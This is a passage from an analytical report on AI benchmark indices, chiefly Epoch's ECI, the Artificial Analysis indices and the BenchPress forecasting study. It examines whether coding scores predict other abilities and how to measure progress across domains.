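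A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to get an ECI, because scores near 0% or 100% are compatible with a wide range of capabilities. Once a model qualifies, all its scores count toward its ECI, including those outside that range.

The ECI gives coding no set weight, so coding's influence depends on which benchmarks are included. Epoch AI's current list, *Included benchmarks*, has several dozen tests, including SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench 2.0, Aider Polyglot, DeepSWE, FrontierCode and GSO. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method, points out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight. Adding another coding test likewise moves the index towards coding, even if Epoch only wanted a newer benchmark.

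### What the residuals show

The ECI can't show that models differ along a single dimension, because its formula allows for only one. Suppose half the tests are about coding and half about translation, and all are equally hard. One model scores 90% on every coding test and 10% on every translation test, and another does the reverse. The fit would give both models the same capability and predict 50% on every test, so every prediction would be off by 40 points. Epoch AI calls the assumption of a single number over-simplified, and its FAQ warns that a highly specialised model can get a low ECI despite being very capable in its field.

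Residuals, the differences between actual scores and the scores the curve predicts, can be used to test whether one number is enough to describe a model's capability. They would look like noise if it were, but if a laboratory's models score above their predictions on one coding test after another, one number does not capture something about coding.

Ho and colleagues fitted an earlier version of the curve to 179 models and 38 benchmarks, using 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible. On average, the predictions explained 71% of the variance on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 81% on those with more than 40. The typical error was therefore about half the error from always guessing the benchmark's average score.

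These figures somewhat overstate how well the fit predicts scores, because the fit used those same scores and the models range from GPT-4 in 2023 to GPT-5 in 2025.

The predictions erred consistently on two benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, they were too low for models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and too high for models such as Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, which tests how well models guess where a photograph was taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this "weak evidence" that Anthropic optimises more for code and Google DeepMind more for images. The pattern matches the "Claudiness" component in Epoch's factor analysis, but that analysis used essentially the same data, so it doesn't independently confirm the pattern.

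### Predicting METR's time horizons

Ho and colleagues also compared their capability estimates with METR's time horizons, which weren't part of the fit. They took a random 60% or so of the models with known horizons, fitted a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the horizon, and kept the rest for checking. The result was

time horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

where C is on the paper's older scale, with GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. If the horizon is in minutes, the formula gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5. The horizon doubles with each extra 0.19 of capability, which is about 5 points on today's ECI scale. Epoch AI gives the same rule of thumb for the time of the index's launch.

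Capability explained 85% of the variance in log horizons. GPQA Diamond alone explained 75%, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough models in common with METR was 62%. FrontierMath explained 97%, but with only about ten models.

SWE-bench Verified predicted METR's horizons worse than guessing the average horizon for every model would have, which gave it a negative R² (the share of variance explained). This is surprising, since METR measures horizons mostly on software tasks. The most likely reason is the small sample. Even the combined capability score covered only about 26 models, which leaves around ten for checking the predictions, and one or two large errors among so few can make R² negative. The result suggests that a mix of benchmarks is a safer basis for predicting METR's results than one coding test, but it doesn't show that coding skill is irrelevant to the horizon.

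A stricter test would use release date alone as the baseline, since capability and time horizon both rise steadily over time. Repeating the check now would require removing METR's horizons from the ECI and refitting the index, because they have since been added to its benchmarks.

### Separate indices for coding and mathematics

Epoch also computes a software-engineering index (SWE-ECI) and a mathematics index (Math-ECI), using the method in its *Domain-specific ECI*. For each index, Epoch keeps every benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general fit, then finds the capability that best fits a model's scores, using only its scores in that domain. A model needs scores on at least two benchmarks in the domain.

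Suppose a model has a general ECI of 150 and takes a coding test with WeirdML's difficulty and slope. It should score 59%, but it scores 70%. The capability that would produce 70% is

145.4 + ln(0.70/0.30) / 0.08 ≈ 156

If this were the model's only coding test, its SWE-ECI would be 156, six points above its general ECI. On a test with ARC-AGI's slope, the model should score 72%. If it scored 83%, again 11 points higher than expected, its SWE-ECI would be only 153.

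This calculation becomes unstable as scores approach 100%. On the shallower test, going from 50% to 52% raises the capability estimate by one point, while going from 95% to 97% raises it by almost seven. If the index relied only on a nearly solved benchmark, two leading models could look far apart because of a couple of answers.

Having few benchmarks also makes uncertainty hard to estimate. Epoch AI estimates it by repeatedly drawing a random sample of the model's benchmarks in the domain, with repeats allowed, and refitting each time. For a model with two benchmarks, about half of these samples contain just one of them, drawn twice. The uncertainty interval then depends heavily on how much the two tests happen to disagree.

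Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (May 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models have a higher SWE-ECI than general ECI in most generations, including recent ones, and a lower Math-ECI. The gap in mathematics may be closing, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both have a Math-ECI within one point of their general ECI, and earlier models had a larger gap.

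"Underperforms" here means that Claude does worse at mathematics than other AI models with the same general ECI. Part of that shortfall can come from Claude's strength in coding, because the general index includes the coding tests. If an index were one third coding, one third mathematics and one third everything else, a model at 156 on coding and 150 on the other two would have a general score of 152. It would appear to be two points behind at mathematics, even though it does as well there as on other non-coding work. A gap of less than one point, like those of Opus 4.6 and 4.7, is therefore little evidence of weakness in mathematics.

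Epoch AI uses a different procedure for cybersecurity because the general index contains almost no cybersecurity tests. It refits everything with 34 additional cyber benchmarks and computes a Cyber ECI from that fit. As a result, some models have a Cyber ECI but no general one, including an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

### Why the SWE-ECI can't show coding running ahead

Epoch AI scales every domain index to rise at the general index's overall pace. It therefore warns that equal growth in the SWE-ECI and the Math-ECI does not show that coding and mathematics are improving equally fast.

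A single capability index can hide real differences in how fast models improve in different domains. In an invented example, leading models go from 20% to 80% on a coding test and from 20% to 45% on a legal test over one year, while the general index rises by 13 points. Because the fit gives each model only one capability value, it has to attribute the different speeds to the benchmarks, so it gives the coding test a steep slope of about 0.21 and the legal test a shallow one of about 0.09. When the analyst uses those slopes to turn the score gains, measured in log-odds, back into capabilities, coding appears to have gained 2.77/0.21, or 13 points, and law 1.19/0.09, also 13 points, even though coding improved faster.

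The domain indices can still show a sudden jump in one domain, or a model family that moves from below its general level to above it. They are useful for comparing models, so they can support Epoch's finding about Claude. But a forecaster who wants to know whether coding as a whole is ahead of other work needs different evidence.

### An index with weights set by hand

Version 5 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, released on 27 October (Artificial Analysis, 2026), is a weighted average of nine evaluations in four categories. Each category counts for 25%. The weights below come from *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, and the last column shows whether the model works by running code or terminal commands.

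| Evaluation | Category | Weight | Runs code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Coding | 15% | Yes |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Coding | 10% | Yes |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Science | 15% | Yes |
| CritPt v2, hard subset (physics) | Science | 10% | Yes |
| AA-Briefcase (long office projects) | Knowledge work | 15% | Yes |
| AutomationBench-AA (workflows across business apps) | Knowledge work | 5% | No |
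| GDP.pdf (questions about long documents) | Knowledge work | 5% | No |
| AA-Omniscience (facts, and avoiding false answers) | General | 15% | No |
| HLE-Diamond (a refined Humanity's Last Exam) | General | 10% | No |

Coding officially makes up 25% of the index, but tests in which the model runs code make up 65%. A model that is good at operating a computer through code therefore has an advantage on most of the index.

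The official weight of coding has also changed several times in a year. In January, programming was one of four equal categories, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*. In the June version, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave coding 24%, with 16% for Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 8% for SciCode. The weight was 20% by September and returned to 25% in October.

None of these weights measures how much coding reveals about other abilities, or how much of the world's work is coding. Artificial Analysis does consider how common coding is in its indices for particular professions, where weights depend on how often each capability comes up in real tasks. Its *Capability Indexes Methodology* gives agentic coding a 15% weight in the engineering index and none in the indices for finance, business operations, law, healthcare and economics.

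Like the ECI, the Intelligence Index correlates with coding scores partly because it contains them. If the four categories were uncorrelated and their scores equally spread out, the coding category would still correlate at 0.5 with the overall average, because it makes up a quarter of that average. If the categories correlated with one another at 0.68, Epoch's median for benchmarks from different categories, coding's correlation with the average would be 0.87.

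Alongside version 5, the company launched a Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* defines as an estimate of general capability based on item response theory. It is closer to the ECI than to the Intelligence Index, and it shares the ECI's limitation that a single scale can't show that capability has only one dimension.

### How the order of the leaders changes

Artificial Analysis has also published a separate Coding Index. The firm MEO Advisors copied that ranking and the general one on 7 June 2026, in MEO Advisors' *AA Coding Index* (2026) and MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026). These are the six models that led on coding:

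| Model | Coding Index | Place | Intelligence Index | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 59.1 | 1 | 60.2 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.2 | 2 | 56.8 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 56.7 | 3 | 61.4 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.5 | 4 | 57.2 | 4 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 53.1 | 5 | 53.6 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 52.5 | 6 | 57.3 | 3 |

Nine models placed in the top 13 on both lists, and the rank correlation between the lists for those nine is 0.75. That is fairly high for models so close together, although the general index also included coding tests. Even so, Opus 4.8 ranked first on the general index, while GPT-5.5 ranked first on the coding index.

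Both Claude models rank lower on coding than in general, which seems to contradict Epoch's finding from a month earlier, but the two coding indices contain different tests. In February the Coding Index consisted of Terminal-Bench Hard and SciCode, according to *Artificial Analysis Coding Index*, a summary on a benchmark directory. SciCode tests scientific programming, and it grouped with science questions in Zhu's analysis. Epoch's pool includes SWE-bench Verified, a repository-repair test on which Claude scored higher than predicted. Both results could hold if Claude is unusually good at repairing codebases and ordinary at scientific programming.

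Version 5 dropped SciCode. Claude Opus 5.5 leads its larger coding test, the 132 tasks of FrontierCode 2.0. 杨 (2026), in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, a report for the Chinese news site DoNews, adds scores for some of the models further down. The table shows five of the models from October:

| Model | Intelligence Index v5 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 46% |
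| GPT-6 Astra | 57 | 42% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50 | 25.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | 25.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32 | 28% |

The first two models rank in the same order on coding and general scores, but coding scores predict little about the general scores of the other three. Those three are within 2.5 points of one another on FrontierCode, a difference of about three tasks, while their general scores range from 32 to 50. DeepSeek's model has the highest coding score of the three and by far the lowest general score.

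The two tests in the coding category also give different results. Kimi K3.1 Pro leads all models on Terminal-Bench 4.0 with 67%, but scores about 25% on the other test. Weighted as in the index, the two scores average about 42%.

Scores also depend on the effort setting. Artificial Analysis gives Claude Opus 5.5 a general score of 35 at its lowest setting and 58 at its highest. That 23-point difference is almost three times the gap between Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon in the table.

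For software work, Artificial Analysis now maintains a Coding Agent Index, the plain average of scores on FrontierCode, Terminal-Bench and SWE Atlas. According to its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, each row is a combination of a model, an agent program and its settings rather than a model alone. Safety rules also affect the scores, because some tasks involve finding and exploiting security flaws. A refusal that ends the attempt scores zero. In other cases the agent hands the task to a second model, often a weaker one, and the result counts towards the original model's score.

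The index had eight versions between May and November 2026. One of the three original tests is gone, another has new, harder tasks, and the third has different graders. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* advises comparing scores only within the current set of tests. A rise in scores from one version to the next therefore can't show how fast models are improving at coding.

In November the lead on the general index changed again. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* puts that model first with 65, and Heute's *Claudes neues KI-Modell Fable 5.2 stürmt an die Spitze* gives the next three as Gemini 4 Carbon (60), Claude Opus 5.5 (59) and GPT-6 Astra (57). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* lists scores for three of the four on a coding test, FrontierSWE v2, and on AutomationBench, the test of business workflows:

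| Model | Intelligence Index | FrontierSWE v2 | AutomationBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | 69.9% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 | 61.2% | 53.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57 | 65.5% | 41.4% |

Fable 5.2 leads Gemini 4 Carbon by almost nine points on coding but trails it by 2.5 points on business workflows. GPT-6 Astra is second on coding and a distant third on workflows. So the newest Claude models still seem stronger at software engineering than at some other work, though a few individual tests are much weaker evidence than a domain index.

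Version 5 has no mathematics test that could show whether the gap Epoch found in that subject has closed. Its closest test is CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems. GPT-6 Astra scores highest on CritPt at 72%, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol at 69%. Claude Opus 5.5, which ranked first on the general index at the time, scores 61%.

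## Whether a few known scores can forecast the rest

Suppose someone uses six models' scores on five coding tests to build a formula that predicts their legal scores. The formula has six adjustable numbers, a weight for each test plus a starting value, so it can match all six legal scores exactly, even if every score is random. It would explain 100% of the variance, but its forecast for a seventh model could be far off. Researchers guard against this with held-out prediction, in which they hide some scores, fit the method to the rest and compare its forecasts with the hidden values. A correlation describes only scores that the analyst already has.

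How hard the forecast is depends on which scores the researchers hide. If they hide one GPT-5.4 score but keep the GPT-5.5 scores, the method can use results from a closely related model. Forecasting scores is harder for a model released after every model in the data, and harder still for a domain where every other test is missing too. That last case comes closest to the question of whether coding predicts other work, and it has the least evidence.

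Much of this work builds on *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto. They condensed each model's scores on the same standard benchmarks into a few components representing its capabilities, then fitted a separate curve from those components to each task they wanted to forecast. Sometimes they fitted the curves to weak models and forecast stronger ones. The second component emphasised mathematics and coding and the third mainly reflected programming, so coding already varied partly independently of other skills. Fewer than 5% of the scores in their tables were missing, which is rare for public data on recent models.

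### Filling in a table that is mostly empty

In the Microsoft Research paper *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) tried to forecast any missing benchmark score from the model's other scores. They gathered results from release announcements, technical reports and leaderboards up to May 2026, then kept models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with at least eight. This left 84 models and 133 benchmarks. Only 2,604 of the 11,172 model-benchmark pairs (23.3%) have a score, or about 31 per model.

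Their method, BenchPress, resembles the way a film service guesses how a viewer would rate a film she hasn't seen. It converts each percentage s to ln(s / (100 − s)), which stretches out differences near 0 and 100, and rescales each benchmark to an average of 0 and a variance of 1. On that scale the forecast is

forecast = model's average + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂

where the two u's describe the model and the two v's describe the benchmark. The method finds the values that best reproduce the known scores, with a penalty on large ones, and then converts the forecast back into a percentage.

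Suppose the average model scores 60% on some benchmark, which is 0.405 on the stretched scale, and the models' spread on that scale is 1. The forecast for a model that is usually 0.8 above average would be 1.205, or 77%. If the u's and v's add 0.2 because the model suits this kind of test, the forecast rises to 80%.

The researchers say that a model's scores are "largely determined by just two numbers", although this formula uses three (the average and the two u's). They chose two dimensions because a simpler method, without the separate average, recovered hidden scores best with two. When they removed the 17 newest models and forecast each from older ones, two dimensions still worked best on the stretched scale, but one, two and three did about equally well on raw percentages.

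In complete blocks of the table, two components explain more than 90% of the variance. But some of these blocks are tiny. One has 13 benchmarks and only six models, so even unrelated tests would produce a high figure.

To test the forecasts, Zeng and Papailiopoulos repeatedly hid half of each model's known scores and forecast the hidden ones. The median error was 4.6 points. Guessing each benchmark's average would have missed by 10.0 points, or by about 8 if the guess were adjusted for the model's overall strength. The median error was similar, at 4.4 points, on a larger table from August 2026 with 129 models and 253 benchmarks. It was 2.9 points on tables built from two independent collections of scores, where guessing the benchmark's median would have missed by 4.1 and 7.0.

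The researchers also had GPT-5.5 forecast the same hidden scores, giving it the model's known scores and the results of five similar models. Its median error was 3.5 points with the real names of the models and benchmarks and 4.7 with the names hidden. Its forecasts may have drawn on published scores or models' reputations in its training data, which wouldn't help with a model that nobody has tested.

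### Coding on the second dimension

All 133 benchmarks have weights of the same sign on the first dimension, which Zeng and Papailiopoulos interpret as general capability. The second separates types of test. These are the benchmarks at its two ends:

| One end | Other end |
|---|---|
| MRCR v1 (long context) | xbench-DeepSearch (web search) |
| BigCodeBench (coding) | HMMT February 2026 (competition mathematics) |
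| RepoQA (long context, about code) | BrowseComp-ZH (web search in Chinese) |
| MBPP+ (short programs) | CyberGym (software security) |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) |

The models furthest towards the coding end are Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4.1, Llama 4 Maverick, Claude Opus 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The five at the other end are GPT-5.4 and four small models. As with Epoch's "Claudiness" component, these positions are relative to each model's overall level, so GPT-5.4 may still be good at coding.

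The second dimension isn't simply coding skill, since CyberGym also involves working with code and is at the opposite end from BigCodeBench. The age of the tests could explain part of the split. BigCodeBench and MBPP+ are older tests of writing programs, while two of the benchmarks at the other end are contests from 2026. Laboratories often report scores on different benchmarks for newer models than for older ones, and the researchers calculated the dimension after BenchPress had filled in the empty 77% of the table. Where a 2024 model falls relative to a 2026 contest may therefore depend largely on BenchPress's estimates.

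### Forecasting a new model

In the main test, BenchPress could learn from models released after the one it was forecasting. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also ran a stricter test on 27 models released after DeepSeek-R1, up to GPT-5.1. For each model, they fitted BenchPress only to earlier releases, gave it one, five or ten of the model's scores, chosen at random, and had it forecast the rest. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten.

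These figures are too optimistic, because the researchers counted the revealed scores as forecasts with zero error. For a model with 30 scores, revealing ten puts ten zeros into the calculation, and the median of all 30 errors is then only about the 25th percentile of the 20 real ones. If the errors follow a bell curve, the median error on the hidden scores alone would be roughly as follows:

| Known scores | Reported median error | Estimated median error on hidden scores |
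|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2 | 9.6 |
| 5 | 4.8 | 6.2 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 5.4 |

The estimate assumes that every model has 30 scores, close to the average in the table. By this estimate, five known scores forecast the rest much better than one does, but ten are only slightly better than five.

A forecast from a single known score is little better than guessing averages, which gave a 10.0-point error in the main test, though the two tests use different models. Similarly, in Amin's regression, a single coding score only slightly improved GPQA Diamond forecasts for models from an unseen laboratory. Forecasts in the BenchPress test improved with five known scores, but those scores came from all subjects. Five coding scores might not help as much, because they would partly repeat the same information.

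### Which scores are worth having

Zeng and Papailiopoulos searched for the five benchmarks that best predict the remaining scores in their table, which would help a laboratory that can run only five on a new model. They started with the best single benchmark and kept adding whichever one reduced the error most. They repeated the search with only cheap benchmarks, then checked all 53,130 possible sets of five from the cheap list.

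| Search | Five benchmarks | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Any benchmark, one at a time | GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro, ARC-AGI-1 | 3.9 |
| Cheap benchmarks, one at a time | GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, Aider Polyglot, MATH-500, AIME 2026 | 4.5 |
| Cheap benchmarks, every combination | GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, Aider Polyglot, MathArena Apex 2025, τ²-bench Telecom | 4.5 |

Each set has exactly one dedicated coding test, either Aider Polyglot or Codeforces (a model's rating on a competitive programming site), and at least two tests of academic knowledge. Coding therefore seems to add information that the other tests lack, but the search always picked GPQA Diamond first. SWE-bench Verified appears in only one of the longer lists of ten, in last place.

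The same happened when the researchers chose benchmarks to get the order of models right. Among pairs of models at least five points apart, GPQA Diamond alone ordered 78.9% correctly. Adding a web-browsing test raised this to 82.5%, and adding Codeforces raised it to 84.5%. None of the first six picks from the list of cheap benchmarks was a coding test.

GPQA Diamond may lead partly because people report it so often. A benchmark can help forecast a model's other scores only if the model has a score on it, so the search favours widely used tests over equally informative ones that few models have taken. The errors in the table are also lower than they would be for a new model, because the researchers chose the sets and measured their errors on the same data, and again counted the known scores as perfect forecasts. They warn against treating the errors as estimates for new models and advise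 anyone with a different table of scores to repeat the search.

In *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, Smola (2026) tested rules for choosing a few benchmarks to forecast a model's other scores. Smola divided the models into ten groups, used nine to choose benchmarks and estimate their correlations, and forecast the hidden scores of the tenth, repeating this over 50 splits. One of the 11 score tables was an early version of the BenchPress data, with 83 models and 49 benchmarks. On that table, no rule was significantly better than picking benchmarks at random. Five random benchmarks explained about 12% of the variance in the hidden scores, and the best rule explained 6%.

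One of those rules uses estimated correlations to pick the benchmarks that should explain the most variance. Based on those correlations, its picks should have explained 76% of the variance in the hidden scores, but the predictions were worse than guessing the average, with an R² of −0.09. Too few models had scores on the same benchmarks for the correlations to be reliable. On a complete table of 5,452 models and the 57 subjects of MMLU, the predicted and actual shares of variance explained were both 92%.

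Two differences may help explain the gap between Smola's 12% and the result from BenchPress, which cut the error by more than half. Smola forecast from at most five known scores per model, while BenchPress had about 15 in its main test. Smola's measure also squares the errors, so a few very bad forecasts can dominate it, while BenchPress's median ignores how large those errors are. Together, the two results suggest that forecasts from public scores are usually reasonable when many scores are known and sometimes badly wrong when few are.

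Where the data were good enough, five well-chosen benchmarks often forecast the remaining scores only slightly better than five random ones. Smola recommends choosing benchmarks so that every test in the table has a close match among those selected. On a table that pooled 118 models and 114 benchmarks from nine leaderboards, this rule explained 61% of the variance and random picks explained 56%, a difference that wasn't significant. An earlier version of the paper recommended a rule from information theory, but Smola withdrew that advice after finding that the evidence depended on a rounding error.

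Another of Smola's experiments is more relevant to coding, although it used embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for search. Smola left out one type of task when choosing benchmarks, then used the chosen benchmarks to forecast scores on that type. They did no better than random ones. Coding tests that represent coding very well would likewise have no particular advantage in forecasting legal or office work.

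### What makes a score hard to forecast

BenchPress's errors vary about 40-fold between models. To find out why, Zeng and Papailiopoulos compared errors across models and benchmarks, and removed parts of the data to see whether the forecasts got worse. They counted a factor only if it was significant at the 1% level on two measures of error.

Models were harder to forecast if they had low scores, weren't reasoning models or had few known scores. Forecasts also got worse when the researchers removed every model whose scores closely tracked those of the model being forecast (a correlation of at least 0.95), or fitted the method only to the oldest third of models. Removing all the other models from the same laboratory as the model being forecast had no clear effect, and neither did a model's size. Benchmarks were harder to forecast if models' scores on them varied widely, if few models had taken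 them or if no other benchmark tracked them closely.

The researchers conclude that they can't reliably forecast scores for a model that has no close match in the table. A model that a laboratory has trained unusually heavily on code, with less effort on everything else, could have no close match. The forecasts would then be least reliable for models whose coding and general abilities diverge.

In another experiment, Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed every benchmark in the same category as the one they were forecasting, and the errors didn't detectably change. A coding score may therefore be about as easy to forecast without any other coding scores, as one would expect if a general ability accounts for most of the differences between models. However, the test pooled 43 benchmarks from all categories, so it could have missed a loss of accuracy on coding alone. It also forecast each benchmark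 from scores in all the other categories, so it doesn't show whether coding scores alone can predict the rest.

In the same data, scores look even more predictable when benchmarks are compared in pairs. Of 132 benchmarks, 127 have a correlation of at least 0.85, positive or negative, with at least one other, and the median benchmark's strongest correlation is 0.97. But some of these correlations are based on only five models. With so few models, a benchmark compared with 100 unrelated ones would reach 0.85 in either direction with about seven of them by chance. GDPval, for example, correlates at 0.99 with WideSearch, a web-search test, on five models. The researchers warn that this isn't evidence about whether office work predicts web search, because all five are frontier models and the stronger ones do better on both.

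### Forecasting paid work

Zhu's study of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard includes a more careful test of whether other benchmarks can forecast GDPval and similar work. Using the same 96 entries as in the factor analysis, Zhu took one of the four "economic" benchmarks at a time as the target and forecast it from the other 11, fitting the method to four fifths of the entries and checking it on the remaining fifth. The forecasts used a form of linear regression that discourages large weights. This is how much of the variance in the four targets different kinds of information explained:

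| Information used | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Release date and scale | 46% |
| First of three factors | 11% |
| Average of the other 11 scores | 77% |
| Three factors | 81% |

(Zhu reports the best method for each row, which for release date and scale was one based on decision trees.)

A model's other scores are therefore far more informative than its age and size. The plain average does well, so the poor result for the first factor doesn't mean that general ability is useless. Zhu notes that the data don't determine that factor's direction very well, and it may have differed between fits.

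The three factors beat the average by 0.037 in mean squared error, with a 95% interval from 0.019 to 0.055. Because Zhu rescaled every target to a variance of 1, that is a gain of 3.7 percentage points in variance explained. In percentage points, the gains for each target were:

| Target | Gain from using three factors | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 2.6 | 1.0 to 4.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 2.8 | 0.1 to 5.6 |
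| τ³-Banking (customer service at a bank) | 5.6 | 0.8 to 10.3 |
| τ²-Bench (customer service with tools) | 3.8 | −1.1 to 8.6 |

The gain was slightly larger for the eight non-economic benchmarks, at 4.8 points on average. So the result suggests that models differ in more than one way, but it doesn't show that paid work needs a separate ability.

The result also depends on the forecasting method. Two methods based on decision trees, which group models by thresholds instead of fitting a line, made much worse forecasts with three factors than with the average. The mean squared error was 0.23 higher for one and 0.18 higher for the other. This is weaker evidence against extra dimensions than it looks, because trees usually need more than 96 entries to handle several inputs, and both fitted worse than the linear method even with the average alone.

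Some of the benchmarks Zhu used to make forecasts were very similar to the targets. When Terminal-Bench 2.1 was the target, the other 11 benchmarks included a harder selection of Terminal-Bench tasks. When GDPval was the target, they included both terminal tests and both customer-service tests. Zhu acknowledges that hiding all four economic benchmarks at once would be a stricter test, but didn't run it. The results therefore don't show how accurate forecasts based only on coding and academic scores would be.

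GDPval was the easiest of the four to forecast, with 88% of the variance explained. In a separate tree-based model of GDPval, the most important factor was the one on which the terminal tests have high weights. This supports using agentic coding scores to forecast office work, though that factor also covers other kinds of test. Some models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Llama 4 Maverick, did much worse on GDPval than predicted from their other scores. A non-reasoning version of Grok 4.3 did 1.14 standard deviations better than predicted.

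*Economic Evaluations of Language Models* compared single benchmarks as predictors of GDPval rankings, but Zhu points out that it covered only ten models. Its occupation-specific tests had an average rank correlation of 0.67. With ten models, a single correlation of that size is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9. Showing that one benchmark forecasts GDPval better than another would take far more models.

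### A 4.6-point error among the leaders

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also checked how often their forecasts preserve the order of two models on the same benchmark. They compared pairs in which at least one of the scores was hidden:

| Pairs included | Right order |
|---|---|
| All pairs except ties | 83.8% |
| At least 2 points apart | 88.0% |
| At least 5 points apart | 92.1% |

Guessing would get half of the pairs right, but some pairs are easy, such as a frontier model against a small model from 2024. The forecasts did less well at finding the best models. When used to pick the top tenth of models on a benchmark, they typically found 72% of the true top tenth, even though some of the scores were already known.

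As with Amin's regression line, the errors are large compared with the gaps between the leaders. If they follow a bell curve, a median error of 4.6 points means a typical error of 6.9, and the forecast gap between two models is typically off by 9.7 (6.9 × √2). Here is how often two independent forecasts would put pairs of leading models in the right order, using scores from the recent leaderboards:

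| Pair and benchmark | Actual gap | Chance of the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2, AutomationBench | 2.5 points | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, FrontierCode 2.0 | 4 points | 66% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6 Astra, AutomationBench | 12.5 points | 90% |

The true chances could be higher, since BenchPress forecasts strong models more accurately than weak ones. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also trained a second method to judge which forecasts are likely to be accurate, and the 20% of forecasts it rated most reliable had a median error of 1.8 points. With an error that small, the chance of ordering Carbon and Fable correctly on AutomationBench would rise to about 74%. But the true chances could also be lower, because AutomationBench and FrontierCode 2.0 are new, and benchmarks that few models have taken are harder to forecast.

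A forecast this accurate can show that GPT-6 Astra probably trails on business workflows, so a company could drop it from a shortlist without paying for the test. The company would still have to run the test to choose between Carbon and Fable.

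## Whether coding has improved faster than other domains

A forecaster who extends a coding trend to other kinds of work has to compare gains over time, not just scores from a single month. The tests used to measure those gains have no common unit.

### Ten points are not always ten points

Kaliaperumal's single-author preprint, *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), includes 14 scores on SWE-bench Verified, from 49% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024 to 97.0% for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. A ten-point gain eliminates a larger share of failures when the starting score is higher. Going from 45% to 55% cuts failures by 18%, while going from 87% to 97% cuts them by 77%. Kaliaperumal therefore used the odds of success (the success rate divided by the failure rate) and estimated that they grow about 5.8-fold a year.

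Small differences in score change the odds a lot near 100%, though. The 97.0% comes from the testing company Vals AI, while *Apodex 1.1* lists the same model at 92.2%. From a starting score of 49%, the odds grew 7.5-fold a year if the later score is 97.0%, and 4.2-fold if it is 92.2%.

Converting scores to odds doesn't make two benchmarks comparable either. Scores jump once models reach the level of a benchmark whose problems are all about equally hard, but they rise gradually on one whose problems range from trivial to almost impossible. This is why Epoch AI's index needs a separate slope for each benchmark.

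Analysts can agree on which models are better and still disagree about how fast models are improving. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) fitted one capability scale to 782 models to measure how fast AI prices fall for a given quality. Six of the benchmarks that link older models to newer ones showed signs that their answers had leaked into training data. Refitting the scale without those six left the ranking almost unchanged (rank correlation 0.998). But under two of the three methods Zhu used to handle measurement error, it roughly halved the part of the price fall that came from rising capability.

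Human working time is the most developed alternative to points. METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, then fits a curve that predicts a model's success from that time. The curve can be written as

success rate = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(β · log₂(t/h)))

where t is the person's time, h the model's 50% time horizon, c the score from blind guessing and β the speed at which success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's software tasks β averages about 0.6, so the odds of failure rise 1.8-fold each time the task length doubles. A model with a horizon of one hour should succeed on about 35% of two-hour tasks and 14% of eight-hour tasks. The attraction is that an hour means roughly the same thing in law, mathematics and programming.

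The method works only if longer tasks are harder for models, and in some domains they aren't. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly about videos under two minutes long and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would give it a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes of video, an estimate that means very little. The method also exaggerates gains when scores are close to 100%. If every task on a benchmark takes a person 30 minutes and β is 0.6, a model that scores 80% has a horizon of about 2.5 hours, and one that scores 95% has a horizon of about 15 hours.

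Measuring a model's progress toward a human baseline is simpler, but the result depends on which humans set the baseline. On the full GPQA, guessing gets 25% and experts score 65%, so a model that scores 60% has covered 88% of the distance from guessing to the expert score. Skilled non-experts score 34%, and the same model has covered almost four times the distance from guessing to their score. A human baseline is also of little use for measuring growth once models pass it, as OpenAI's o1 did on MMLU in late 2024, with 91.8% against an estimated 89.8% for experts.

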